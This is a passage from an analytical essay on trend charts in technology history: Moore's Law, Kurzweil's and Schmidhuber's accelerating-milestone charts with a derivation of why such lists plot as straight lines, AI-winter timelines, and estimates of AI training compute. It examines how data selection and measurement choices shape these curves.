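The historian Christophe Lécuyer separates Moore's Law, the rule that Moore himself used, from "Moore's band", his term for the spread of trajectories that individual firms followed. The trend can continue without any firm staying on it for long. Intel, Moore's own company, led in memory chips for 15 years, then left the business in the mid-1980s, when prices had collapsed and Moore estimated that making the next generation would require $400 million in new facilities. Other firms made those chips, so a chart of the best memory chip at each date does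 not show Intel's exit.

Even a single firm's products need not follow one line. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, an average of one doubling every 24 or 25 months, which matches the two-year rule. When Tuomi plotted nearly all of Intel's processors in between, however, he found a doubling time of about 22 months in the first decade, about 33 months after the 80386 of the mid-1980s, and about 54 months within the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families.

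The later surge that brought the average back to two years came largely from putting memory on the same chip as the processor. In June 1998 Intel sold a Celeron processor with 7.5 million transistors. A couple of months later it sold another version with 19 million, and the extra transistors were memory, which is much denser than processing circuits. The count rose because engineers moved a component from one chip to another, so the aggregation happened inside a single product.

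A chip's position on the horizontal axis also depends on which date the chart maker uses. Memory chips of 16 kilobits came on the market in 1976, but shipments peaked around 1983. Either date is defensible, and on a line that doubles every two years, the seven-year gap corresponds to a factor of about 11. Tuomi points out that most graphs of Moore's Law do not specify which date they use.

### Japan, the roadmaps and the heat

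Mollick starts with trade to explain why the line then became steadier. Before the late 1970s American firms made many kinds of chip with many incompatible techniques, and a new generation was late whenever the few firms able to make it were late. Then the industry settled on memory chips that buyers treated as interchangeable, which made it easier for outsiders to enter the market. Between 1976 and 1979 the Japanese government paid about $250 million, or 40 per cent of the cost, for a joint research programme among five electronics companies.

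For the 64-kilobit generation of memory chips, American firms tried to get ahead by building in techniques they would need for the next generation, and nearly all of them ran into delays. Japanese firms upgraded their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of world sales. Since the cost of a memory chip falls steeply as output grows, late entrants had to match low prices while their own costs were still high.

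This punished firms for being too ambitious as well as too slow, so Mollick thinks foreign competition kept the industry on pace. Without the Japanese firms, the American delays would have postponed the generation and slowed the trend. Mollick fitted a line to 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, which gave a doubling time of about 26 months and accounted for 76 per cent of the variation. By then commentators treated the pace as a property of the chips themselves.

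Thomas Misa, a historian of technology, adds governments and committees. Misa, in *Moore's Law, 1965-2016*, credits changes within the industry, three shifts in US federal policy and the rise of industry roadmaps. Policy certainly made cooperation easier. In 1984 Congress reduced the antitrust risk for firms that did research together, and from 1987 the Defense Department paid about half the budget of Sematech, a consortium of American chip makers. The roadmaps, first national and then international, set out the dimensions that future chips would have and when. Misa (2019), in *Dominance of the Digital (1990–2016)*, describes companies all aiming exactly where their peers were aiming. (He also has Moore predicting a doubling every 18 months, so the figure Moore disowned has caught historians as well.)

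A roadmap was useful because no company made everything. Lens makers, chemical suppliers and university laboratories had to plan years ahead to have their parts ready for the same generation of chips. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody describes the law as a target that lets such organisations coordinate without knowing each other's plans. He argues that even chief executives feel bound by it because each believes the others are.

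Agreeing on a target did not guarantee that engineers could meet it. For decades smaller transistors had also run at lower voltages, so designers could make chips faster without overheating them. Around 2004 Intel and AMD hit what Misa calls a "thermal wall" and began putting several slower processors on one chip. The industry ended its international roadmap in 2016.

### Ceruzzi's challenge

Paul Ceruzzi, a historian of computing at the Smithsonian Institution, thought his colleagues had been avoiding determinism. In *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism* (2005), he argued that the steadiness of the trend should make them take it more seriously. He noted that none of the wars, recessions and cultural upheavals since 1960 shows in the curve of chip density. If social forces shape technology, as Pinch and Bijker held for the bicycle, forces that large should have affected the curve.

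Misa replied that technical change is a contingent construction shaped by political forces. Ceruzzi later wrote, in the IT History Society's *Moore's Law Again, and a (Possibly) Naked Emperor*, that he had been "provocative" in suggesting that social construction was an emperor without clothes, and that he did not believe it. He still said that the curve unnerved historians, including him.

MacKenzie had complained years earlier that scholars took the chip trend as given and studied only its effects. He expected it to prove a self-fulfilling expectation, like the supercomputer designers' rule, and Mollick's history partly answers his complaint. Moore shared their view, saying in 1996 that the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because everyone knew that a firm that left the curve would fall behind. Tuomi denies that the law drove the industry at all, and attributes the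 growth to unusual conditions in which chip makers could sell almost anything they produced.

### Evidence that could settle it

One test is whether the trend came before the belief, and here the determinists have a good point. Moore told Mollick that he didn't think anybody was planning a business around the law in 1975, by which time chips had already gone from one component to tens of thousands. The Technium adds that the density of magnetic disks began growing exponentially in 1956, well before Moore's article. Something other than belief in a trend produced that growth. One candidate is physics. In 1967 Carver Mead, the Caltech engineer who later named the law, calculated that shrinking a transistor improved it in nearly every respect, so engineers faced few trade-offs. Another candidate is the customers with large budgets who bought the first chips.

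Belief can still explain why the later pace was so regular. If it does, people should be able to change the pace by deciding to, and there is evidence that they did. Moore recalled that once chip makers saw that they were bringing out a new generation every three years, they moved to two years to get ahead of competitors. "We changed the slope," he said. The pace of improvement in disk drives also depended on more than the technology. IBM, which dominated the industry, raised the density of its drives by about 25 per cent a year for some 35 years, a rate that suited its profits. When rivals with smaller drives began improving faster, IBM raised its target to 60 per cent, and by the late 1990s the industry was exceeding 100 per cent.

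The opposite test is to look for a trend that people kept believing in after the physics had changed, and processor clock speed is a clear example. In the early 2000s Intel expected to reach 10 gigahertz by about 2011, and it had the money, the engineers and the competitive pressure to try. Two decades later the fastest desktop processors run at about 6 gigahertz. Expectation was not enough to keep the trend going, as MacKenzie had said of such prophecies in general.

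Ceruzzi's evidence is weaker than it looks. Part of the steadiness of Moore's Law came from people who left out the flat years, changed the product on the chart, or altered the doubling time. Politics can also shape a smooth curve. The Cold War does not appear as a bump in the 1960s because Cold War spending was already funding chips at the first data point. Ceruzzi is still right that an enormous improvement continued through changes of government, market and leading firm, and that a historian who says it could easily have gone otherwise needs to show where.

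The best evidence would come from an industry that pursued smaller chips without sharing the American and Japanese timetable. The Soviet industry might have qualified, but its engineers copied Western designs for much of the period, so it is not an independent case.

### Kurzweil's five technologies

Kelly's strongest reply to the idea that Moore's Law is self-fulfilling was a chart by the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil took 49 well-known computing machines, going back to about 1900, and plotted how many calculations per second each could do for $1,000. The machines belong to five technologies: electromechanical calculators, telephone relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. On a logarithmic scale, the points follow a line that curves gently upwards. Moore's Law covers only the last part of that line, so it could not have guided the makers of the earlier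 machines.

A price measure can follow a change of technology that a transistor count cannot, because buyers want computing for their money and do not care how many transistors provide it. In Kurzweil's explanation, each technology improves quickly, runs into limits and gives way to another. That is a reasonable account of vacuum tubes and transistors.

Extending the measure back to 1900 means combining machines that did different jobs. The tabulators built for the 1890 American census counted holes in punched cards. The relay machines that helped break the German Enigma cipher tested its possible settings and were never for sale. Someone has to convert that work into "calculations" and assign a price to a wartime project, and the result depends on how they do it. Newton similarly credited Galileo with answering a question Galileo had not asked.

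The choice of machines favors successful ones. The source list for the 2005 version, *Moore's Law The Fifth Paradigm*, consists mostly of computer chronologies, online museums and a table of processors compiled by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Machines appear in such sources because they are famous, and they are often famous because they were the fastest of their day or because later computers descended from them. This hindsight selection is strongest in the early decades, where there are few points. Adding the calculators that offices actually bought in each decade would show whether the line describes computing in general or only its most famous machines.

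The early part of the chart can be imprecise, as its first point shows. The investor Steve Jurvetson has kept the chart up to date, and a reader of his post *Moore's Law over 125 Years* (2023) asked why Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine stood at about 1898, when Babbage designed it in 1837. The reader wondered if the point was really Percy Ludgate's 1909 design, and guessed that both would fit the line. Neither inventor finished a machine, and both designs could fit only if Ludgate's were millions of times better value, since even at the slow early pace the line doubles more than 20 times in 72 years.

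Jurvetson also says that the trend is "exogenous to the economy", because the Depression and the world wars made no meaningful difference to it. But the chart has forty-nine machines over a century, or about one every two years, which is too few to show a five-year slump. He notes that it leaves out thousands of products below the frontier, including everything Intel had made in the previous 13 years. And governments ordered some of the machines it does show for a census and a war.

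### How the extended line has done since

Kurzweil's forecasts count in his favour because anyone can compare the line he published with later machines, and some of the forecasts were specific enough to be proved wrong. In the mid-2000s he expected supercomputers to reach 10^16 calculations per second around 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He also said that growth would continue after one technology reached its limits. Clock speeds stalled soon afterwards, but computing per dollar kept growing as graphics processors, which do thousands of simple calculations at once, took the lead. Jurvetson's earlier version of the chart, *Transcending Moore's Law* (2009), eventually ran to 2016, and the 2023 version continues to Nvidia's H100, an AI chip.

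It was slower than he forecast, though. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10^16 calculations per second around 2023. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in late 2022 for about $1,600, does about 8 × 10^13 operations per second on 32-bit numbers, or 5 × 10^13 per $1,000. That is about 400 times less than he forecast, or between eight and nine doublings. Counting operations on shorter, less precise numbers, which AI programs often use, narrows the gap but doesn't close it. It also changes what counts as a calculation, just as the transistor count changed when Intel added memory.

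Jurvetson nevertheless advises businesses to plan on the trend continuing for the next 20 years as it has for the past 120, but his own figures imply that its pace has changed. He gives a total improvement of 10^19 times, or 63 doublings, and says that computing per dollar has doubled every year for the past 35. That leaves 28 doublings for the 90 years before, about one every three years. Twenty more years at the recent pace would multiply computing per dollar by a million, while the earlier pace would multiply it by about 80. Either would continue the line, and the pace will depend partly on whether anyone keeps paying for chip factories, which Misa says now cost more than $20 billion each.

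## Charts of accelerating milestones that point to a singularity

Kurzweil saw his computing chart as one example of a broader rule. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he argued that any evolutionary process, biological or technical, uses the results of one stage to produce the next, so its rate of progress grows exponentially. People also put more money into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, which raises the growth rate. He estimated that the rate of paradigm shifts, his term for switches from an exhausted technology to its successor, was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. (He seems to have counted each decade at the pace it ends with. Smooth doubling gives about 15,000.) He calls the result the Singularity, a period of change so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly, and dates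 it to 2045.

Such a broad rule needs evidence from outside computing. Kurzweil looked for it in the whole history of life.

### The countdown chart

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil plotted major events on a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The events run from the origin of life nearly four billion years ago through complex cells, reptiles, mammals, primates, stone tools and speech to agriculture, writing, printing, the telephone and the computer. The points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil reads as continual acceleration, with biological evolution leading directly into technology.

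Kurzweil's chart aggregates on a very large scale. The time between mammals and primates depended on mutation and extinction, while the time between the telephone and the computer depended on engineers and customers. The chart also mixes types of sources. Its source note, *Countdown to Singularity*, lists mostly research papers for the fossils and, for the inventions, an encyclopedia, a pictorial history of wheels and a computer museum's timeline.

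Kurzweil expected readers to suspect that he had picked events to fit the line, and replied that the trend "does not depend on my particular selection of events". To support this, he combined fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The lists disagree about dates and about which events matter, so the points form a thick band, but it follows the same line. He then plotted twenty-eight clusters into which the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis had grouped the events, and the band became thin again.

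### Schmidhuber's halving gaps

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found a similar pattern, starting with the history of his own field. His series begins with Wilhelm Schickard's mechanical calculator of 1623. About two centuries later Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer, and about a century after that Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Konrad Zuse supplied the theory and the first working machines. The World Wide Web followed after another half century, in 1990. If the gaps keep halving, the next breakthrough comes around 2015 and the series converges around 2040, which Schmidhuber calls Omega.

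The pattern holds only if he leaves out the transistor and the microchip, which he treats as faster switches and therefore as predictable progress. That is a reasonable view for a theorist, but an engineer who added them would get growing gaps of about 6, 11 and 32 years between Zuse's computer and the Web.

Schmidhuber then extended the pattern to all of human history. Counting a lifetime as 80 years, he placed great events at 512 lifetimes before 2040, then at 256, 128 and so on down to one half, allowing an error of not much more than 10 per cent in each date. The slot for about 1400 covers events centuries apart, including gunpowder, which the Chinese invented in the ninth century, and the Reformation, which began in 1517.

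### Why the line comes out straight

Suppose a writer has no theory of progress and simply keeps events so that each is a fixed fraction as old as the one before. Let t(k) be the age of event number k, and let r be the number of times older it is than the next event. Then

t(k+1) = t(k)/r

and the gap between the two events is

t(k) − t(k+1) = t(k)(1 − 1/r).

Taking logarithms gives

log(gap) = log t(k) + log(1 − 1/r).

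The last term is a constant, so log gap plotted against log age is a straight line with a slope of exactly one. Changing r moves the line up or down but doesn't change its slope. The derivation doesn't depend on what the events were, so it would work equally well for earthquakes or popular songs.

With r = 2, the gap after each event is half that event's age. An event 128 lifetimes old (10,240 years) is followed by a gap of 5,120 years, then one of 2,560, and so on. The gaps after any event add up to that event's age, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the series always converges on the moment from which the writer measures ages. That date equals the date of the last event plus the gap before it, which for Schmidhuber's computing series is 1990 + 50 = 2040.

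The table repeats his scheme with the zero point at 1900. An educated person in 1900 could have chosen the events in the last column.

| Lifetimes before zero | Date if zero is 2040 | Events in Schmidhuber's list | Date if zero is 1900 | Events for a list made in 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 8200 BC | agriculture | 8340 BC | agriculture |
| 64 | 3080 BC | writing | 3220 BC | writing |
| 32 | 520 BC | Greek democracy and science | 660 BC | Greek city-states, coinage |
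| 16 | AD 760 | printing in China, spread of Islam | AD 620 | birth of Islam |
| 8 | 1400 | Renaissance, voyages of exploration | 1260 | Mongol Empire |
| 4 | 1720 | Enlightenment, steam engines | 1580 | Copernican astronomy, overseas empires |
| 2 | 1880 | electricity, germ theory | 1740 | Enlightenment, steam engines |
| 1 | 1960 | computers, spacecraft, DNA | 1820 | railways, electromagnetism |
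| 1/2 | 2000 | personal computers, the Web | 1860 | Darwin, undersea telegraph cables |
| 1/4 | 2020 | none yet | 1880 | telephone, electric light |

A writer in 1900 could have added long-distance electric power (1891) and X-rays (1895) to the table, and would have found history converging on 1900. Moving the convergence date from 2040 to 1900 barely changes the oldest rows, because 140 years is a small part of several thousand. If an error of 10 per cent is allowed, events more than about 1,400 years old cannot be used to tell the two dates apart. The date of convergence therefore depends almost entirely on the last few events, and Schmidhuber himself observed in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* that recent events are the hardest to judge.

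Real lists follow the rule only roughly, but their points still look like a line. In the version of Modis's list with 27 milestones, each gap is between about a third and nine-tenths of the age of the event before it. Those fractions differ by less than a factor of three, which is small on an axis that covers eight powers of ten. The points also can't stray far upwards, because the next event on a list of past events can't come later than the present, so the gap is never larger than the age.

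### Memory as an explanation

Schmidhuber suggests a reason people would make lists that give a straight line, and it undercuts his own chart. People and societies may give equal amounts of memory to periods that double in length the further back they go. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would get as much memory as events from four to eight lifetimes ago. Someone who remembers history this way will keep about the same number of events from each doubling of age, which is the pattern the derivation requires for a straight line.

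He adds that he was born in 1963, would very much like to see 2040, and may be finding patterns that suit him. He also imagines a historian in 1525 who noted Western printing around 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation after another 24. From those dates, the historian could have concluded that history would converge around 1540.

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter critical of Kurzweil, gives a similar explanation for his chart. Most people can name many individuals from the last two centuries, a few from the seventeenth and hardly any from the twelfth, though plenty happened then. The chapter compares this to the view from the top of a skyscraper, where only the largest distant buildings stand out. It also lists developments that Kurzweil's chart omits and that don't fit its pattern, including gunpowder, Newton's physics, germ theory and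 the periodic table.

The biological milestones have the same problem. Kurzweil mostly chose steps on the way to humans, so his chart follows one branch of life, as the museum's row of horses does. Primates and apes make sense as milestones only to someone who knows that humans later evolved from them, so choosing them is hindsight selection as well as teleology.

### Whether the lists are independent

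Modis (2006) says in *The Singularity Myth* that Kurzweil's fifteen lists of milestones were not compiled independently, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. Kurzweil took fourteen of the lists from two of Modis's articles and made the fifteenth by averaging thirteen of them. Modis had dated one of the fourteen himself, because the biochemist Paul Boyer gave it to him without dates, and another consisted of Modis's own guesses. He says the remaining twelve heavily influenced both. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with its own dates, and one source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

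*The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (Korotayev, 2018) offers a better test by comparing Modis's list of 27 milestones with a list of 20 compiled by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov. Panov did not know of Modis's work, used mostly Russian sources, and had no source in common with him. The lists hardly match for long stretches, but Korotayev found that nearly the same curve fits both. For Modis's list, the number of milestones per year is about 2.05/(2029 − t), where t is the calendar year, so the curve becomes infinite in 2029, compared with 2027 for Panov's list. Korotayev concludes that evolution on Earth follows a simple mathematical regularity.

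Panov's list rules out copying but not a shared viewpoint, because both men were looking back from about 2000 and both followed life through apes and early humans to industrial society. If people remember the past the way Schmidhuber suggests, two strangers writing in the same decade will produce similar curves that become infinite soon after they write. More lists from around 2000 would therefore add little. A list written in 1900, or one made by a rule that didn't depend on human ancestry, would be a much stronger check. If such a list also converged near 2029, the memory explanation would be much harder to defend.

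Korotayev's formula also shows that the chart doesn't fit Kurzweil's law, which describes exponential growth. Exponential growth doubles in equal periods. On a line of slope one, the rate doubles each time the remaining time halves, so one doubling takes two billion years early on and 25 years near the end. This is hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite at a finite date, as Stine's speed curve did. Korotayev doesn't expect anything infinite to happen, and thinks change is more likely to start slowing down at that date.

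### Extending the line

Kurzweil's chart stops about thirty years before his book was published. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the blogger Kevin Drum, who agreed with him about machine intelligence, extended the line to the previous month. The extended line implied that major inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart. This follows if the gap between an invention and its successor is about half the invention's age, since an invention two weeks old should then have had a successor a week later.

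Kevin Kelly took this further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, Kelly wrote, it would have pointed to a singularity in 1800. Kelly also said that any graph with two logarithmic axes will point to the present, which is too strong. A complete list of events exactly a century apart would give a flat line, because every gap would be 100 years. The chart points to the present only when the listed events become sparser further back in time.

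In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because a logarithmic axis of years before the present has no room for the future. He said the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past. He is right about the axis, but this is an odd defence of a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It also means the chart supports only the claim about the past, and the choice of events could produce the appearance of acceleration by itself.

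Kelly and Modis attacked Kurzweil's idea that technology is reaching the "knee" of an exponential curve, where growth becomes explosive. Modis drew the same curve on four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. Kurzweil agreed that the curve looks the same everywhere but argued that its consequences differ. When the early internet grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared, but growth from 10 million to 80 million affected society at large. This is a good answer, but it means the timing of the knee depends on what people do with the technology and cannot be read from the shape of the curve.

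Modis expects growth to follow an S-curve, which looks exponential early on and then levels off. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he calculated that the exponential pattern implied more milestones in 2025 than in the whole twentieth century. His list has only about three for that century, but each combines several advances, such as DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy, and it would be hard to name four of that size from 2025 alone. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he noted that the exponential pattern also implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that he had seen none. This check is weaker, since someone else might count the smartphone or deep learning as milestones.

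Some of his own curves have failed too. In 2012 he wrote that internet use had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of Americans and would not rise much above 67 per cent in the European Union. More than 90 per cent of people in both places now use it. An S-curve must level off, but data from its early part are a poor guide to its ceiling.

### Measures fixed in advance

Change may have sped up, but the derivation shows that a list of milestones could look this way whether or not it did. The evidence therefore has to come from measures that do not depend on judging which events were important.

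World population is one example of real acceleration. By the figures Modis gives, it took roughly 740 years to double at its pace between the time of Christ and the mid-seventeenth century, about 260 years at the pace of the next two centuries, and about 95 at the pace of 1850 to 1950. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to nearly two thousand years of population data and found that it became infinite on 13 November 2026. The curve kept fitting until the early 1970s, when growth began to slow. World population is now a little over eight billion.

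For forecasting, Kurzweil prefers a different chart, which plots how long communication technologies took to reach mass use against ordinary calendar time. The telephone took decades and the mobile phone far less. He defines mass use as adoption by a quarter of the population in advanced countries, and this fixed threshold is a clear improvement on a list of great events. But a technology invented in 1990 could appear on a chart made in 2005 only if it reached the threshold within fifteen years, while the telephone could appear despite spreading slowly. The chart therefore leaves out recent technologies that are slow to spread. Anyone repeating the exercise would need to include all the inventions of each period, even those that haven't reached mass use.

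The evidence from computer chips is more mixed. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports a calculation by economists at Stanford and MIT that keeping Moore's Law going took about eighteen times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. This increase is consistent with Kurzweil's law, since he expected spending to rise, but it is evidence against his idea that each generation of technology makes the next easier to produce.

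## Timelines of AI and charts of training compute

People usually draw AI's milestone chart as a wave. It rises after the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that established the field, then falls into an "AI winter" of lost funding and interest in the 1970s. It rises again in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules, and falls into a second winter. The last rise begins in 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network trained on graphics processors, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, then came to dominate the field, and the curve climbs to the present.

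Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, collected sixteen drawings of AI's history from papers, blogs and talks, rescaled each to run from −10 at its coldest point to +10 at its hottest, and combined them. The combined timeline shows 1995 to 2010 as a winter. Yet between 2000 and 2010, research boomed on software agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf, and on the Semantic Web, a plan from 2001 to add machine-readable meaning to web pages so that agents could reason about them. None of the sixteen drawings marks a boom for either subject.

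Fifteen of the sixteen drawings date from 2017 or later, after deep learning had become dominant, so hindsight selection is a likely cause of the gap. Failure alone can't explain it, because expert systems also disappointed their backers and still get a peak in the drawings. It probably mattered more that people stopped counting the work as AI. The standard classification of computer science, for example, lists the Semantic Web under information systems.

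Pitkäranta and Hyvönen are open to a similar objection, since they want readers to remember the early agents partly because agents are fashionable again. A 1996 survey warned that companies ignoring agents might be committing "commercial hara-kiri", and three years later its author conceded that expectations had been too high. If today's agents succeed, the next timelines may well present the 1990s agents as forerunners, as bicycle histories did with Lawson's Bicyclette.

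Whether a period was an AI winter also depends on whom one counts. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM), the historian Thomas Haigh reports that the AI group within the main American society of computer scientists had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By mid-1978, after what should have been the worst years of the winter, it had 3,500. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became more common in books throughout the 1970s. Haigh thinks the funding cuts fell mainly on a few elite laboratories, whose researchers later gave the keynotes and wrote the memoirs. These researchers shaped what newcomers knew of the past, as textbook writers do in Kuhn's account.

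Joining a society takes little commitment, so these figures show interest in AI but are weak evidence about money or results. Haigh accepts that the methods of the time failed to deliver what their inventors had promised. In his next column for Communications of the ACM, he argues that the real AI winter began with the collapse of expert systems and lasted two decades. That slump overlaps with the boom Pitkäranta and Hyvönen describe, but both accounts can be right, because one field can lose prestige while another publishes more papers.

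In *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026) organize the history by what researchers thought intelligence was, such that a machine could have it, rather than by waves. They suspect that the more interesting question about the recent acceleration is whether it is "a change in kind or a change in budget", and that benchmark curves can't settle it. Outsiders can at least try to estimate the budgets.

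### Counting the operations

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as one addition or multiplication. Developers often don't publish the figure, so researchers estimate it in one of two ways. If they know the hardware, they multiply:

compute ≈ chips × training time × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved

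If chart makers know a model's size and how many tokens (words or parts of words) it trained on, they can estimate its training compute. For each token, a language model does about two operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the network) to make a prediction, and about four more to compute how to adjust the parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10²³ operations.

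Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, made the first famous chart of training compute in 2018. They plotted 15 systems and found that compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than elevenfold a year. In 2021 Alex Lyzhov pointed out that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. The papers on the two systems came out about 31 months apart, and on the 2018 trend compute should have grown about 500-fold in that time.

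*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 systems going back to 1952 and divides them into three trends.

| Trend | Systems | Doubling time | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952 to 2010, all systems | 19 | 21 months | 17 to 29 months |
| 2010 to 2022, regular-scale systems | 72 | 6 months | 4 to 9 months |
| late 2015 to 2022, large-scale systems | 16 | 10 months | 8 to 17 months |

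"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" explains the 2018 result in "AI and Compute" as a mixture of two trends. In late 2015 a few large companies began using far more training compute than anyone else, so a single line drawn through ordinary systems at first and these much larger ones afterwards is too steep.

### Who gets a dot

To enter the dataset, a system had to include a learning component, report experimental results and advance the state of the art. It also had to be notable, which meant having more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in performance, or use in a notable setting. Systems from 2020 onwards had not had time to collect citations, so Sevilla and colleagues used their own judgement.

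The learning requirement excludes most of what researchers called AI before 1990 from the chart. Expert systems ran on rules that people wrote by hand, so they have no training compute. The Semantic Web is missing for the same reason. The early points are systems such as Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 and Arthur Samuel's checkers program, and only 19 of them cover 58 years. Like the museum's row of horses, they show the ancestry of the approach that won. That selection is appropriate for a chart of how much compute machine learning has used, but it misleads readers who take the line for the history of AI.

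Selecting systems by citations also adds some of them years after publication. The neural language model that Yoshua Bengio and colleagues published in 2003 received most of its citations after neural networks came to dominate language processing, so a list compiled by the same rule in 2005 would have left it out. Neural language models that had little influence are still missing.

Sevilla now directs Epoch AI, a research institute that maintains a much larger version of the dataset and has changed its criteria for notable systems. The *Epoch Database Guide* counted a system as notable if it improved the state of the art on a recognised benchmark, had more than 1,000 citations, had historical relevance or was in significant use. Newer documentation raises the citation threshold to 5,000 and also admits a model if its training cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1 per cent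 of the cost of the most expensive model so far.

The cost rule is sensible for a database of important models but awkward for a chart of compute, because a system can now be included for using a lot of compute, the quantity the chart plots. No early system cost close to $1 million to train, so a fixed threshold adds expensive models only at the recent end of the chart, which tilts a fitted line upwards. The 1 per cent rule does less harm because its threshold rises with the record. Epoch AI also has a narrower category of "frontier" models, those among the top ten in training compute when they were released. This rule is clear and can be applied without hindsight, but it defines the frontier by compute and ignores capability.

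### What moves the slope

Sevilla and colleagues published enough alternative fits to show which choices matter.

| Choice | Doubling time one way | Doubling time the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning starts in 2010, or in 2012 | 5.6 months | 5.7 months |
| "Large-scale" has a strict cut-off, or a loose one | 10.3 months | 11.6 months |
| Record-setters since 2016 without two AlphaGo systems, or with them | 7.5 months | 8.5 months |
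| All systems from AlexNet to the end of 2017, or to early 2022 | 3.7 months | 5.7 months |
| Large-scale systems from 2015 to the end of 2017, or to early 2022 | 3.0 months | 10.7 months |

The starting date of an era, which historians of AI argue about, has almost no effect on the estimated doubling time of training compute. The cut-off for large-scale systems also matters little, even though Sevilla and colleagues first picked those systems out by eye and then set a numerical threshold to match. Their text and table disagree about the record-setting systems. The text gives a doubling time of one year when AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are included, so those two systems may have a larger effect than the table shows.

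How fast training compute appears to grow depends on the chart's end date. Training compute for the largest systems grew 16-fold a year in data through the end of 2017, a figure based on only seven systems, but little more than doubled each year in data extending to 2022.

Combining AI domains into one trend distorts it less than one might expect. When each domain is fitted separately, training compute doubled every 6 months for vision systems and every 5 months for language systems. Game-playing systems followed no consistent trend, and Sevilla and colleagues removed a handful of systems that used unusually little compute, mostly from new areas such as poker, which makes the remaining trend look more regular. They expect that adding obscure papers would make the early doubling time slightly longer. None of these changes would overturn the main finding that growth sped up greatly around 2010,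 because the estimated ranges for doubling times in the two periods are far apart.

The distinction between regular and large-scale systems has held up less well. In the 2022 fits, large systems used about 1,300 times as much compute as regular ones in 2016 but only about 30 times as much in 2022, so the two trend lines, if extended, would meet within about five years. Sevilla and colleagues warned that the slower growth of large systems might be noise, and it probably was, at least in part. In May 2024 Epoch AI estimated that training compute for frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five a year, doubling every five to six months.

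### Who pays for the next point

Before 2010, training compute grew at roughly the pace of Moore's Law, so researchers could keep up with the trend by replacing their computers. After that, new computers alone were not enough, because training compute doubled every 5.7 months, or grew 4.3-fold a year. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every two years, it grows only 1.4-fold a year, so spending must triple every year to stay on trend. An outside estimate put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $4.6 million. Six years of tripling would raise that to more than $3 billion.

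Sevilla and colleagues discuss funding and list tight budgets, chip shortages and the difficulty of building large clusters as possible causes of a slowdown. In a 2022 report for a Georgetown University research centre, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser extended the 2018 trend and concluded that it was unsustainable. The objection that such charts imply inevitability therefore applies to anyone who extends the trend without accounting for its cost, but not to these researchers.

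### Kaplan's statement

Sevilla and colleagues called compute a quantifiable proxy for progress in machine learning. A disclosure from the end of 2026 bears on how good a proxy it is. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. He added that public estimates have typically been too high.

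Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* dates the first model above 10²⁵ operations to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. At the growth rate from 2024, four times a year, that level would reach about 6 × 10²⁶ by March 2026, so most of the year's Claude models used less than a sixth of what the trend implies.

This weakens the right-hand end of the chart, where many points are outsiders' estimates of undisclosed figures. It doesn't show that the compute trend has ended, since another company may have trained something much larger. But if the estimates are too high, the true slope is flatter than the published one. Estimating compute from a model's price or test scores requires assuming that its developer was about as efficient as everyone else, and that assumption fails when efficiency improves quickly.

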